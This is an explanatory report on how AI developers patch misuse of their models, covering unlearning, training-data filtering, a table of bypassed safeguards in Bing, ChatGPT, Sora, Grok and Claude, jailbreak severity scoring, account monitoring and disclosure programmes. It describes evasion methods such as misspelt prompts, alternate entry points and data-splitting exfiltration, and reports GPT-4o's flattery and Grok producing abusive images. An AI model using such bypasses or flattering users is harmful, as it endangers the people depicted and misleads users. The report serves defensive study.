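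Later work found that much of the knowledge remained in the models after unlearning. Łucki and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, recovered most of the dangerous abilities in RMU models by training them on ten unrelated examples. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) retrained models on some of the facts that unlearning was supposed to have removed, then tested them on other removed facts that nobody could infer from the first set. The models regained 88% of their original accuracy on those other facts. Nasr and colleagues cite both papers among six that exposed weaknesses in unlearning.

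Most of these attacks require access to the model's parameters or permission to retrain it. Users of a chat service have neither, so unlearning may protect a hosted model better than an open-weight one. But some developers let customers retrain hosted models, which could bring the knowledge back.

Unlearning is too slow for most urgent patches because the developer has to decide what the model should forget, collect text covering what it should forget and what it should retain, and test the effect on related subjects. Deciding what the model should forget is especially difficult for dual-use subjects such as cybersecurity.

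### Leaving material out of the training data

Developers can keep knowledge out of a model from the start instead of trying to remove it later. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several language models from scratch after filtering out training text that could help with biological weapons. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by commercial standards.

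The filtered models had much less knowledge of the dangerous subject, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. The models also resisted attempts to restore that knowledge by retraining them on up to 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of text about biological threats, more than ten times as much as models protected after training could resist. This is far better than the results for unlearning, probably because the filtered models had to learn the subject anew rather than recover hidden knowledge.

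Filtering is also the slowest of these methods. It works only before or during training, so a developer who discovers a misuse after release has to build another model, which can take months. It suits dangers that depend on specialised facts and that the developer can identify in advance. It would have been much less useful against the pictures of cartoon characters in cockpits, because the model assembled them from harmless parts.

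The filtered models could also use the missing dangerous information in their answers when the researchers put it in the prompt. A chatbot that can search the web might find that information itself, so its developer would still need filters on what the chatbot reads and writes.

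## What the cases share and where they differ

The developers in the public cases blocked words, restricted features, retrained filters and, in one case, went back to an earlier version. None rebuilt a model to remove an ability. In the table, the brackets after each patch latency show when it starts: at the first public report, the first private report to the developer, or the release of the product or update.

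| Case | Patch | Patch latency | First reported bypass | Kind of evasion | Shown by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing, Twin Towers, October 2023 | Keyword block | About 1 day (public) | Within hours | Description without the name | The Verge |
| ChatGPT, image links, December 2023 | Check on web addresses | About 8½ months (private) | Within a day, in part | Splitting the data | Rehberger |
| Microsoft Designer, January 2024 | Stricter text filter | At most 4 days (public) | None reported | Unknown | Nobody |
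| Copilot Designer, March 2024 | Keyword block | 2 days (public), 98 days (private) | Same day | Subjects missing from the list | CNBC |
| GPT-4o, flattery, April 2025 | New system prompt, then earlier version | About 5 days (release) | None reported | Does not apply | Nobody |
| ChatGPT, ShadowLeak, August 2025 | Ban on altered web addresses | 44 to 53 days (private) | 47 to 56 days | Splitting the data | Radware |
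| Sora 2, cartoon characters, October 2025 | Block on named characters | At most 8 days (release) | At most 3 weeks | Misspelling, description | Users, journalists |
| Sora 2, Martin Luther King Jr., October 2025 | Block on one person | At most 16 days (release) | Unknown | Unknown | Nobody |
| ChatGPT, ZombieAgent, December 2025 | Limit on links in emails | 81 days (private) | At most 66 days | Another route out | OpenAI, Check Point |
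| Grok, 9 January 2026 | Paywall on the reply bot | At least 7 days (public) | Same day | Other entry points | Bloomberg, NBC News |
| Grok, 14 January 2026 | Ban on edits into revealing clothing | At least 12 days (public) | Within about a day | Other entry points, other garments | The Verge, Reuters |
| ChatGPT, Lockdown Mode, February 2026 | Fixed limits on many routes | Does not apply | At most 217 days | Another feature of the app | Check Point |
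| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Withdrawal, then retrained classifier | 20 to 22 days (private) | None reported for the same harm | Unknown | Nobody |
| GPT-5.6, before July 2026 | Repairs between rounds of testing | Unknown | Often within hours of testing | New universal jailbreaks | AISI |

In ten of the 14 cases, someone reproduced the harm after the patch, and in six of those ten it took about a day or less. Patches that took longer to release did not reliably last longer. Microsoft blocked Twin Towers prompts in a day and OpenAI took eight and a half months to release its fix for image links, yet testers got past both fixes, at least in part, within a day.

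xAI answered Reuters with an insult and no details. The other developers do not appear to have denied the bypasses listed here, although Microsoft and OpenAI did deny the weakness that Shane Jones first reported in December 2023, from which the 98 days run.

### Patches that fit the report but miss the harm

OpenAI updated Sora 2 soon after launch to stop it from generating copyrighted characters. 404 Media's *OpenAI Can't Fix Sora's Copyright Infringement Problem* describes how a reporter got past the update by scrambling a game's title and by describing a cartoon family without naming it. Sora refused prompts that named a living streamer, but the same approach produced a close imitation. Users were still finding ways past the restrictions on 21 October 2025, according to The California Tech's *The 'Wild West of the Internet' Returns* (2025). OpenAI's filter evidently depended heavily on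 the wording of prompts, although the characters' owners had objected to what appeared in the videos.

Microsoft's repair of Designer does not fit this pattern, because Microsoft apparently worked out quickly from one victim which wider group needed protection. The scandal concerned Taylor Swift, and Platformer reported that Microsoft blocked the relevant keywords within a few hours. A fuller fix followed within four days and also protected other celebrities. B&T's *X-Rated AI-Generated Taylor Swift Images Force Microsoft, X Into Changes* quotes a user complaining that requests for Kylie Jenner, Zendaya and others now returned "generic girls". Complaints from the people a patch is meant to stop are better evidence than a company's statement, though these cover only the first few days and the methods that group already knew.

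A narrow patch can also have the right scope. OpenAI blocked videos of King, which is what his estate had asked for. Nobody has published a test of whether a misspelt name gets past that block.

### The ability behind the filter

404 Media argues that Sora can draw Nintendo's characters because OpenAI trained it on them, and that OpenAI cannot remove such material because the model depends on it. On this view, filters can only hide the ability.

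This explains why a successful bypass is so rewarding, but not why some patches last longer than others. Fable 5 can still find software flaws, and nobody has publicly repeated the Amazon result since the new classifier was introduced. 404 Media concedes that OpenAI could do more to check finished videos, which it describes as more expensive but effective.

Removing material from the training data would also achieve less than the argument implies, since Bing's model assembled its hijacking pictures from harmless parts.

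### Entry points left open

xAI restricted Grok's reply bot and left the app and website alone. OpenAI's first check on image links protected ChatGPT's website but not its iPhone app, and Lockdown Mode did not control pop-up windows. Eli Smadja, head of research at Check Point, told The Hacker News that AI security controls are "only as strong as the wider application environment around them". An attacker could also have filled the pop-up with a fake ChatGPT update and persuaded the user to download malware, so the gap exposed people to more than the data theft that Lockdown Mode was meant to prevent.

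But closing every other entry point would not have helped in the Bing or Fable 5 cases. People got round Bing's filter by typing into the same box as everyone else, and Amazon's researchers reached Fable 5's blocked behaviour through ordinary requests to fix code.

A developer can come closer to eliminating this cause than any of the others, because a company can list all its own apps, websites and programming interfaces but not every wording of a request. xAI had four main interfaces for Grok, and testing the same photo in all four would have taken an afternoon.

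### Requests that look alike

A filter that reads only the request cannot tell whether a script that triggers a software flaw is for a programmer or an attacker. Pictures raise a similar difficulty. Windows Central's *Microsoft censors Copilot following employee whistleblowing* asked whether a generated picture of a bloody car crash differs from a film that shows one.

A Reuters reporter asked Grok for humiliating pictures of a male colleague, said the man had been abused as a child, and then said the colleague had seen the pictures and was crying. Grok kept producing them, according to the Irish Examiner. Dual use cannot excuse this, because the reporter's wording made the purpose clear. Three rival chatbots refused every request of this kind.

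Where harmful and harmless requests do overlap, a broader block stops more of both. About a week after Sora 2's launch, users said they could hardly generate anything without a violation error, according to 404 Media's *People Are Crashing Out Over Sora 2's New Guardrails*. Microsoft acknowledged in Copilot's refusal message that "sometimes even safe content can be blocked by mistake". 404 Media reported that Microsoft banned the word "Disney" in Bing only briefly.

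Even so, how broad a block can be depends on how well the developer's filter separates harmful requests from harmless ones, which the developer can improve with work, and on how many complaints it is willing to accept. Sangfor's retrained filter caught more gambling requests while wrongly blocking far fewer harmless ones. Anthropic knew that Fable 5's large safety margin would frustrate users and accepted this so that it could release the model's other abilities. Anthropic says it also doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the safeguards in the month before launch.

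### Who sets the deadline

Windows Central observed that Microsoft often adjusted Copilot's safeguards only after pictures had made headlines. Jones's experience supports this, since Microsoft acted two days after his public letters, although he had been writing to the company for three months. OpenAI took 81 days to fix ZombieAgent after a private report. Radware published its findings on 8 January 2026, more than three weeks after the fix, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* (2026), so OpenAI faced no public pressure over that attack before it fixed the flaw.

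Publicity does not always bring a quick fix, as ChatGPT's image-link leak showed. *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) reported that by 3 January 2026 Grok's account on X had posted that lapses had been found and that "we" were "urgently fixing them". The first restriction came six days later. Although there was no scandal, OpenAI repaired GPT-5.6 between AISI's rounds of testing because it had a release to prepare.

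Developers seem to move fast when each day of delay hurts them, whether through bad press, a late launch or, for Anthropic in June 2026, an order that had taken its best model off the market. This pressure produces a quick fix but not necessarily a complete one. Officials generally applauded X's announcement of 14 January, the Irish Examiner reported, though the European Commission was more cautious. Much of the pressure had eased before anyone outside the company could have measured what the patch covered. Over the next two days, Grok's chatbot complied with 45 of Reuters' 55 requests.

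### When speed helps and when only coverage does

A simple average shows how much a faster patch is worth. Suppose a hole stays open for *L* days, during which a share *s*₀ of attempts succeed. The patch then holds for *D* days, during which a share *s*₁ still succeed. If people make the same number of attempts each day, the average success rate over the whole period is

(*L*·*s*₀ + *D*·*s*₁) / (*L* + *D*).

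The figures below are invented. The period is 100 days and 80% of attempts succeed before the patch.

| Patch | *L* | *D* | *s*₁ | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow, slow | 10 days | 90 days | 60% | 62.0% |
| Narrow, fast | 1 day | 99 days | 60% | 60.2% |
| Wide, slow | 10 days | 90 days | 5% | 12.5% |
| Wide, fast | 1 day | 99 days | 5% | 5.8% |

Saving nine days lowers the average by less than two percentage points with the narrow patch but cuts it by more than half with the wide patch.

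The limits of each approach explain the difference. An instant patch still leaves an average of *s*₁ from what it does not cover. A perfect patch that arrives after *L* days still leaves *L*·*s*₀ / (*L* + *D*), which is 8% for a ten-day delay. The narrow patch's 60% is far above that, so the developer should widen its coverage. Speed would help the wide patch more, since its 5% is already below 8%.

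Both situations occurred in the Grok scandal. After xAI restricted the reply bot, the number of pictures it produced of people in minimal clothing fell by more than 95%, so each day earlier would have prevented a great many pictures. On the chatbot, 82% of Reuters' attempts succeeded after the patch, so introducing the same rule on 2 January would have done little for the people whose photos users uploaded there.

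OpenAI's image-link fix had the opposite problem, arriving about 260 days after Rehberger's report. Even a perfect fix by then would have left the leak open for about 70% of the year after his report.

How long a patch lasts also matters. If users find a way around the wide, slow patch after ten days and the developer again takes ten days to respond, the hole is fully open half the time and the average rises from 12.5% to 42.5%.

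The assumption of a steady number of attempts is often wrong, because misuse tends to surge while a trick is fashionable. If 90% of all attempts are spread evenly over the first ten days, replacing the slow narrow patch with the fast one lowers average success from 78% to about 62%. A crude keyword block deployed within a day can therefore be worthwhile during a surge, even if determined users get around it.

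The formula also counts attempts, but harm can continue after the last successful one. People on X viewed the Taylor Swift images more than 45 million times before they were removed, according to AI Incident Database's *Microsoft Designer*, and changing the generator could not remove copies that already existed.

### Variants in ordinary software

Software companies also release patches that cover only the reported attack. Stone (2022), of Google's security research team Project Zero, studied zero-days, which are flaws that attackers exploit before a fix exists. Researchers had detected and disclosed 18 in 2022 by 15 June. At least nine were variants of flaws that vendors had already patched, and four of the 18 were variants of zero-days that attackers had used in 2021.

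The share was slightly lower over the full year. The Record's *More than 40% of zero-days in 2022 were variants of previous vulnerabilities* reports that researchers found 41 zero-days in 2022, down from 69 in 2021. Security Affairs' *In 2022, more than 40% of zero-day exploits used in the wild* gives the number of variants as 17, or about 41%.

Some of the mistakes resemble those in the AI cases. For one flaw in Windows and one in the Chromium browser, programmers blocked the path the demonstration attack took but left the underlying fault, and attackers reached it by another path. Programmers fixing an iPhone flaw checked that a number was not too large but forgot to check that it was not too small.

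Other patches worked until somebody undid them. In another post, Stone (2022) traced a flaw in WebKit, the engine behind Apple's browser, that programmers fixed completely in 2013. They reintroduced it three years later while reorganising the code and did not fix it again until January 2022, after attackers had used it.

Stone concluded that more thorough patches and repeated tests of old flaws could have prevented at least half of the 18. These measures suit the parts of an AI service that are ordinary code. In autumn 2026, outside companies found two flaws in ChatGPT's page preview, which Check Point told The Hacker News were separate faults in the same component. A search of that component for similar faults might have found both. Such a search is less useful when the weakness is in how a model responds to language.

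Hosted models have one advantage over phones, because OpenAI or Microsoft can change a hosted model for every user at once, as long as the change covers every entry point. Beer (2022), also of Project Zero, described flaws in a graphics chip. The chip's maker had already fixed them, but phones from Google, Samsung, Xiaomi and Oppo had not yet received the update. The developer of an open-weight model cannot change copies that people have already downloaded.

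### Why the GPT-4o rollback worked

OpenAI repaired GPT-4o in April 2025 by changing the system prompt and then restoring the previous version, and needed no filter. It had released the faulty update on 24 and 25 April and monitored user feedback and other early signs over the weekend before acting. The company took about a day to complete the restoration so that the service would stay stable.

Among other changes, the update had trained the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting flattery. The previous version lacked this training, so restoring that version removed the new fault from every conversation, however the user phrased a question. The rollback could not remove any flattery that the older model already showed. OpenAI was still testing longer-term fixes when it announced the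 rollback in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

Nobody was attacking this patch, either. Most people who received flattery had not asked for it, and some had liked it. Users responded well to the update in a small trial before release, and OpenAI released it although some of its expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI later called the decision to release it wrong.

xAI's repair of Grok in July 2025 worked for a similar reason, since an update had restored old instructions and the company could take them out again.

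Misuse is harder to fix by rolling back the model because the new ability is usually what the company is selling. Bing had used DALL·E 3 for only about a week when the Twin Towers pictures appeared. Returning to the older model would probably have stopped many of these pictures, since Bellingcat found that rival generators struggled with such complicated scenes, but Microsoft would have lost the better pictures that brought people to the product. Anthropic did, in effect, roll back when it withdrew Fable 5 and left customers with older models, but only under a government order.

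French authorities opened their investigation four days after Grok's photo editing launched on X. xAI could have removed the feature everywhere on X, restoring the service it had run at Christmas and closing two of the four entry points. Instead, it restricted the feature in stages.

### Patches that make no news

Ten of the 14 cases involve a bypass, but this does not mean that about 70% of all patches fail, because failed patches get more publicity. Journalists write about a patch when someone gets around it, and security researchers build their reputations on attacks that work, so neither group has much to publish about a filter that permanently stops a misuse.

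A public record may be a poor guide to how often patches fail. Suppose reporters cover 15 patches and find that 12 failed, a failure rate of 80%. If the developers made 200 patches in total, the true rate could be 10% (20 failures) or 60% (120 failures), with reporters noticing only 12 of the failures in both cases.

Some successful patches are documented only by chance. On the day of its release in 2022, ChatGPT would write cheerful verse about the Nazi Party, but within a day it refused the same request. Bellingcat mentioned this in passing ten months later, in an article about a different product. The Designer fix may also have succeeded, since it has no reported bypass.

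The public record also misses some failures, because attackers keep effective jailbreaks secret and the victims of a leak like ShadowLeak may never notice it.

The software figures have the same limitation. Stone counted how many exploited flaws were variants of patched ones, not how many patches failed. Vendors fix many flaws that never appear in a list of zero-days.

Comparisons within a single case are more reliable because they don't depend on how many other patches went unreported. AI Forensics measured the reply bot's pictures before and after xAI's restrictions, and Microsoft's response to Jones can be timed from both his private and his public reports.

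Calculating a true failure rate would require a list of every patch, made before anyone knew which ones would hold. Sangfor's log comes closest, with 14 of 15 threats handled automatically in about two months. But Sangfor kept the log itself and counted a threat as handled once the new filter passed the company's own tests, whether or not an attacker later got through.

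## Incident response when models are more capable

SecureBio's results for Astra concern much graver harms than an offensive picture. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) divides the risk of deploying a model into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. The company writes that better training and safeguards have steadily reduced the likelihood, while the possible damage grows as models gain abilities and access. If failures become half as likely but ten times as damaging, the expected harm is five times as large.

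When a model produces millions of sexualised pictures, a patch that stops 95% of them prevents most of the harm. That doesn't hold if a single answer could help someone shut down a power grid or grow a dangerous virus. A later patch can't take back what the attacker has learned, so the developer has to ask whether any serious attempt will succeed before the patch is in place.

### One success before the fix

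Suppose that serious attackers make *n* attempts before a fix takes force, and that each attempt succeeds with probability *q*, independently of the others. The chance of at least one success is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

With two serious attempts a day (an invented figure), the results are:

| Time until the fix | Attempts | *P* if *q* is 1% | *P* if *q* is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 2 | 2.0% | 0.2% |
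| 10 days | 20 | 18.2% | 2.0% |
| 100 days | 200 | 86.6% | 18.1% |

The average success rate is the same within each column, but the chance of a disaster rises steeply with the delay. When *P* is small, it is roughly *n* × *q*, so delivering a fix in one day instead of ten reduces the risk about as much as making the filter fail a tenth as often.

This assumes that the fix closes the hole completely. If 0.5% of attempts still succeed and there are two attempts a day, at least one success within 70 days is more likely than not.

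Real attempts are not independent. Two hundred people copying the same failed prompt are little more dangerous than one person who tries it, but if somebody shares a universal jailbreak, most later attempts may succeed. Nobody outside the companies knows how many serious attempts there are, and the companies can count only those they detect.

Developers will probably never get *q* down to zero. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes a mathematical proof published in June 2026 by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST. According to the proof, no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt. So a working prompt always exists, but an attacker could still take years to find one.

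Since some attempts will eventually succeed, a developer needs a plan for responding to them. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) set out an early one in *Deployment corrections*, written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. The plan has four stages: preparation, monitoring and analysis, execution, and recovery and follow-up. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) summarises the possible corrections. A developer can restrict particular users, limit how often they use the model, remove a feature, forbid a type of use or shut the model down. It can also combine these measures, and it should decide in advance what would trigger each one.

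### Judging how serious a jailbreak is

A trigger is useful only if people agree on how bad a jailbreak is. In June 2026, Anthropic and the US government disagreed about exactly that when the government forced Claude Fable 5 offline. In early July Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, on which it had been working with partners in Project Glasswing. It scores a jailbreak on four axes:

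| Axis | Question | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take an attacker beyond existing tools? | No further | Expert-level results, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many targets and kinds of attack does it work on? | A single software flaw | Many |
| Ease of weaponization | How much work turns it into a real attack? | Skilled prompting and many retries | One prompt, or a few tries |
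| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker obtain it? | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public |

The combined scores place a jailbreak at one of five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. If "several" meant four, a critical jailbreak would be 64 times as serious as a low one.

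A jailbreak with no capability gain is rated CJS-0, whatever its other scores. For all others, reviewers may raise the calculated level but not lower it. They may raise it, for example, if the jailbreak has revealed a critical flaw in widely used software or if the developer has no quick way to patch it.

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a common piece of Java software that became public in December 2021. In two hypothetical examples, a jailbroken model finds the flaw that month, when no other tool could, and the jailbreak is rated serious. In a third, a present-day model finds the same flaw, but the jailbreak is rated CJS-0 because every scanner now detects the flaw and the attacker gains nothing from the model's help.

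Comparing a jailbreak with existing tools makes sense, because blocking an answer that any scanner gives prevents little harm. But it also means that a company can lower the ratings of jailbreaks of other companies' models by releasing a capable model with weak safeguards. The Amazon finding that led to Fable 5's withdrawal would probably rate near the bottom of the scale, since Anthropic showed that other models could find the same flaws. The scale therefore supports Anthropic's position in that dispute. It may still be right, but officials have a reason to want someone other than Anthropic to apply it.

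Resilient Cyber raises the same problem of ownership, arguing that a scale maintained by the companies it grades will have no more credibility than a software vendor's ratings of its own flaws. The article favors having an existing industry body run the scale. It suggests a scoring system from OWASP, a non-profit security group, as the best fit, though the article's writer is a founding member of that project.

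Grading an incident already depends on the developer's account of it. SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic disputed a hacker's claim in June to have jailbroken Fable 5. Outsiders could not inspect the usage records behind the company's response.

Another objection comes from two decades of experience with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. CVSS measures how bad a flaw could be, without considering whether anyone is exploiting it or what the affected computer does. Resilient Cyber cites research that found choosing repairs by CVSS score alone was no better than choosing at random. The American cybersecurity agency CISA has since stopped basing federal repair deadlines on CVSS.

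The CJS scale has a similar gap, because none of its four axes covers what the model is connected to. The same jailbreak is far more dangerous in an agent that can change a company's live systems than in a customer service chatbot. The discoverability axis also makes the rating unstable. A jailbreak that one trusted researcher keeps secret gets the lowest discoverability score, then the highest on the day it leaks, when the developer has the least time to respond. A developer that sets its repair deadlines by the scale would do better to assume that every serious jailbreak will leak.

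### Withdrawing a model or falling back to a weaker one

Withdrawing a model is the only correction that blocks every wording of an attack at every entry point, and a company can do it in hours. Whether it is worth the cost depends on figures that nobody knows well. Suppose a model's absence costs its users and developer $20 million a day, and a successful attack would do $10 billion of damage. Withdrawal is then worth the cost if the daily chance of such an attack is above 0.2%. With two serious attempts a day, that chance is 2% if each attempt has a 1% success rate, but only 0.02% if the success rate is 0.01%. Experts could easily disagree by a factor of 100 about the success rate of a new jailbreak, and so reach opposite conclusions from the same calculation.

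The withdrawal also hurts security teams, who lose a tool for finding and repairing flaws while attackers can switch to another company's model. O'Brien and colleagues listed such coordination problems and the damage to the company itself among the reasons developers might avoid corrections. If only one company withdraws its model, it loses customers to rivals whose models may have the same weakness.

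Amazon told Anthropic about its finding, and within days the model was unavailable. The next company to find a jailbreak in a supplier's model may also hesitate to report it if its business depends on that model.

Sending only the risky requests to a weaker model is much less disruptive, and the developer can start as soon as it can recognise them. But this adds little protection if the weaker model can do the same work, as with Opus 4.8 and the flaws in Amazon's report. It also fails when the original classifier misses a risky request, because that request never reaches the weaker model. During an incident, a developer could limit the second problem by temporarily sending all requests on a subject to the weaker model, much as Anthropic did with biology when it launched Fable 5.

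A model is easiest to withdraw before release, when no customers depend on it. In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview because it judged that the model could do too much damage. In August OpenAI held back Astra after early tests suggested that the model might reach the top tier of hacking ability in the company's risk framework, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers' requests far less often*. OpenAI released it the following month. Such delays give developers time for testing, but they don't address jailbreaks that people discover only after release.

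### Reserving risky abilities for vetted users

A developer can also let the public use most of a model's abilities and reserve the most dangerous ones for people whose identity and work it has checked. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many cyber defenders faced high refusal rates from leading models. In August 2026 OpenAI expanded Daybreak, its programme for such users, into two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives them GPT-5.6 Sol without the filters around it. Daybreak Red adds GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version trained to refuse less and to do better at tasks such as finding unknown flaws.

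OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) compares how often each model carried out requests for advanced work, such as getting past a login system or combining several exploits:

| Model | Who can use it | Requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with filters | The public | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol without filters | Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
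| GPT-5.6-Cyber | Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the filters raised the figure by only half a percentage point (first two rows), so Sol's own training was enough to refuse nearly all of these requests. The jump to 95.0% came from retraining. For this kind of request, vetting a user and switching off the filters changes almost nothing unless the developer also provides a model that refuses less often.

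The figures are limited because OpenAI wrote the test itself and measured whether a model responded, not whether its answer worked. The test also used plain requests, and a universal jailbreak might raise Sol's response rate well above 1.5%.

A model's willingness to do a task is also different from its skill at it. On a test of turning a flaw in Chrome's V8 engine into a full exploit, Sol without filters beat all other models, including the specialised one, under the standard limit of 300 turns. The public model therefore already has much of the dangerous ability.

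Vetted access has a clear benefit. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two previously unknown flaws in V8 that an attacker could have combined. They reported the flaws to Google, which issued a fix. They also found more than 400 flaws in the core of a popular operating system that could give an attacker greater control of a computer. A patch that made every model refuse such work would have left those flaws for others to find.

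An identity check does not show what someone will do with the model. A vetted employee may misuse it, and a thief can take over a vetted account. Microsoft sued over Azure keys stolen from paying customers, whose access other people had resold. OpenAI requires legal declarations and monitors accounts, and from September 2026 it made individual Daybreak users log in with a physical security key. The physical key makes theft harder but does not help if malware controls the computer after login.

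OpenAI also lets companies such as Accenture, IBM and CrowdStrike build the Daybreak models into their own products and services. This gives more defenders access to the models, but each product is also another way for attackers to reach them, and OpenAI has to trust another company to secure it.

Vetting can also exclude the people who most need help. A volunteer who maintains a widely used program may have no employer to vouch for them, and a small hospital may have no security team to apply. The developer has to decide which countries and organisations to trust, and that choice has political consequences. An appeals process would help, as would a simple way for maintainers of important free software to qualify.

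### Monitoring accounts

Filters judge one request or conversation, but attackers usually need several tries. Monitoring can stop them between the first failure and the first success. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *q*, and after each failure the developer detects and bans the account with probability *d*. The chance that the attacker succeeds before being banned is

*q* / (*q* + *d* − *qd*).

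If each attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding (*q*) and a 10% chance of getting the account banned (*d*), an attacker with one account has about a 9% chance of succeeding before being banned. With ten accounts, the chance rises to about 62%. Without monitoring, an attacker who kept trying would eventually succeed. Bans are therefore much more effective when new accounts are hard to get, which is one reason to require a verified identity for access to risky abilities.

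An attacker can also split a task across several accounts or companies, so that each receives only a harmless part. Developers could detect more of this by sharing information about banned users, but a mistaken ban would then do more harm. Most alarms are false, and a shared blacklist could shut a wrongly flagged security researcher out of every leading model at once.

A developer can have a person review each alert before it bans anyone, but reviewers' attention fades. Anthropic found that users of its programming tool Claude Code approved about 93% of its permission requests, and paid less attention to each one as the number grew. Staff who review thousands of false alarms face the same temptation to click through alerts without checking them.

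Monitoring also requires the developer to keep and read records of private conversations, which some customers will not accept. It may find the attacker only after an attack has succeeded. Banning the attacker then prevents further misuse, but the records can be more valuable, because the developer can learn from them what the attacker obtained and whom to warn.

### How jailbreaks reach the developer

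None of these responses can start until the developer learns of the jailbreak. In August 2026, Rich Barton-Cooper of the research training programme MATS and Adam Gleave, who runs the testing organisation FAR.AI, wrote in AI Frontiers that jailbreak reporting works badly and that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered any concrete route for it. Both companies run bounty programmes for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but researchers have to be accepted, sign a secrecy agreement and be graded by rules they cannot see.

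The secrecy terms are broad. Anthropic's terms forbid participants to disclose even resolved jailbreaks without its consent, and OpenAI's cover all prompts, answers, findings and communications. Secrecy is sensible before a fix, because a working method of getting weapons information from a model is dangerous in anybody's hands, but it is much harder to justify afterwards. The terms also do not make clear whether a researcher may warn a second company whose model has the same weakness.

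Researchers outside these programmes may have nowhere to report a jailbreak. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that Grok had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated response. Google argues that a disclosure programme is the wrong tool because such faults need long-term work by several disciplines, and it points users to the feedback buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the buttons and found no way to describe a jailbreak method and no promise of a reply. They also dispute Google's premise, since some defences can use a few examples to block a whole class of jailbreaks.

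They suspect that companies also leave reports unanswered for fear of lawsuits, because a written record of a danger could later help prove negligence. This guess fits a system in which a company loses nothing by not answering.

Anthropic's HackerOne channel for cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 is more open than its weapons programme. Anyone can submit without a secrecy agreement, publish once the timing is agreed, and tell other affected companies. The channel pays nothing and covers only cybersecurity. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference between the two programmes to outside pressure after the Fable 5 suspension, not to the severity of the risk.

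In early December 2026, Anthropic faced a complaint that a way past Claude's safeguards still worked after it had been reported. Kuszmar (2026), in *How I Turned AI to the Dark Side*, a July article in IEEE Spectrum, described ways past the safeguards of nearly all major language models. Two of his seven methods worked on Claude, and Anthropic marked both as "resolved", according to iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek news report. Kuszmar tried one of the two again a few days before Anthropic's stock market debut, which McQue (2026), in *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*, dates to 19 November. He says that exactly the same prompts still worked and that Anthropic did not answer his emails.

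The method, known as Inception, was already public before July. CERT Coordination Center's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) had described it in April 2025, almost 19 months before the retest. The centre, known as CERT/CC, is part of Carnegie Mellon University and coordinates the repair of software flaws.

Anthropic does not appear to have replied publicly, and the claim rests on Kuszmar's word. "Resolved" might mean that Anthropic fixed one version of Claude and the fault returned in another, or that somebody closed the report without a fix. The severity is also unclear, because the methods produced recipes for petrol bombs and drugs and advice on enriching uranium, but much of that kind of information is easy to find. If Kuszmar is right, though, the reported prompt still worked without a new bypass. Repeating that prompt is the minimum check for any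 patch, and it would have exposed the failure.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to publish their grading rules, accept reports all year and limit secrecy to harmful outputs and full prompts. For the longer term, they propose an independent clearinghouse that would check who is submitting, grade each jailbreak by a common standard and notify all affected companies and governments at once. Researchers would keep the jailbreak confidential for a limited period while the companies worked on fixes, then receive credit and a payment funded by the companies. The clearinghouse would also publish how many jailbreaks each model had and how long each fix took.

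They follow the example of CERT/CC, which has done similar work for software since 1988. In July 2026, a group of university researchers released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems into CERT/CC's process.

The proposal would produce the dated records that most cases of misuse lack. However, a single store of working jailbreaks would be a valuable target for any intelligence service, and developers could refuse to take part. Kuszmar's complaint suggests a further limit. CERT/CC had already published Inception and Anthropic had apparently marked it as resolved, so a clearinghouse that recorded "time to fix" from the developer's own statement would have counted the case as a success. The clearinghouse would need to test each fix itself and retest it after every new model release.

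### What the law requires after an incident

Companies have firm legal deadlines for reporting some AI incidents, but those deadlines mostly apply only after harm has occurred. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and possible corrective measures, to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as a death, serious damage to health or property, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights.

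The voluntary code of practice that companies can use to show they comply with the EU AI Act sets deadlines, in days, for reporting serious incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| Rule | Event | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days after learning of the model's involvement |
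| EU code of practice | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model | 5 days |
| EU code of practice | A death | 10 days |
| EU code of practice | Other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |
| California | Critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery |
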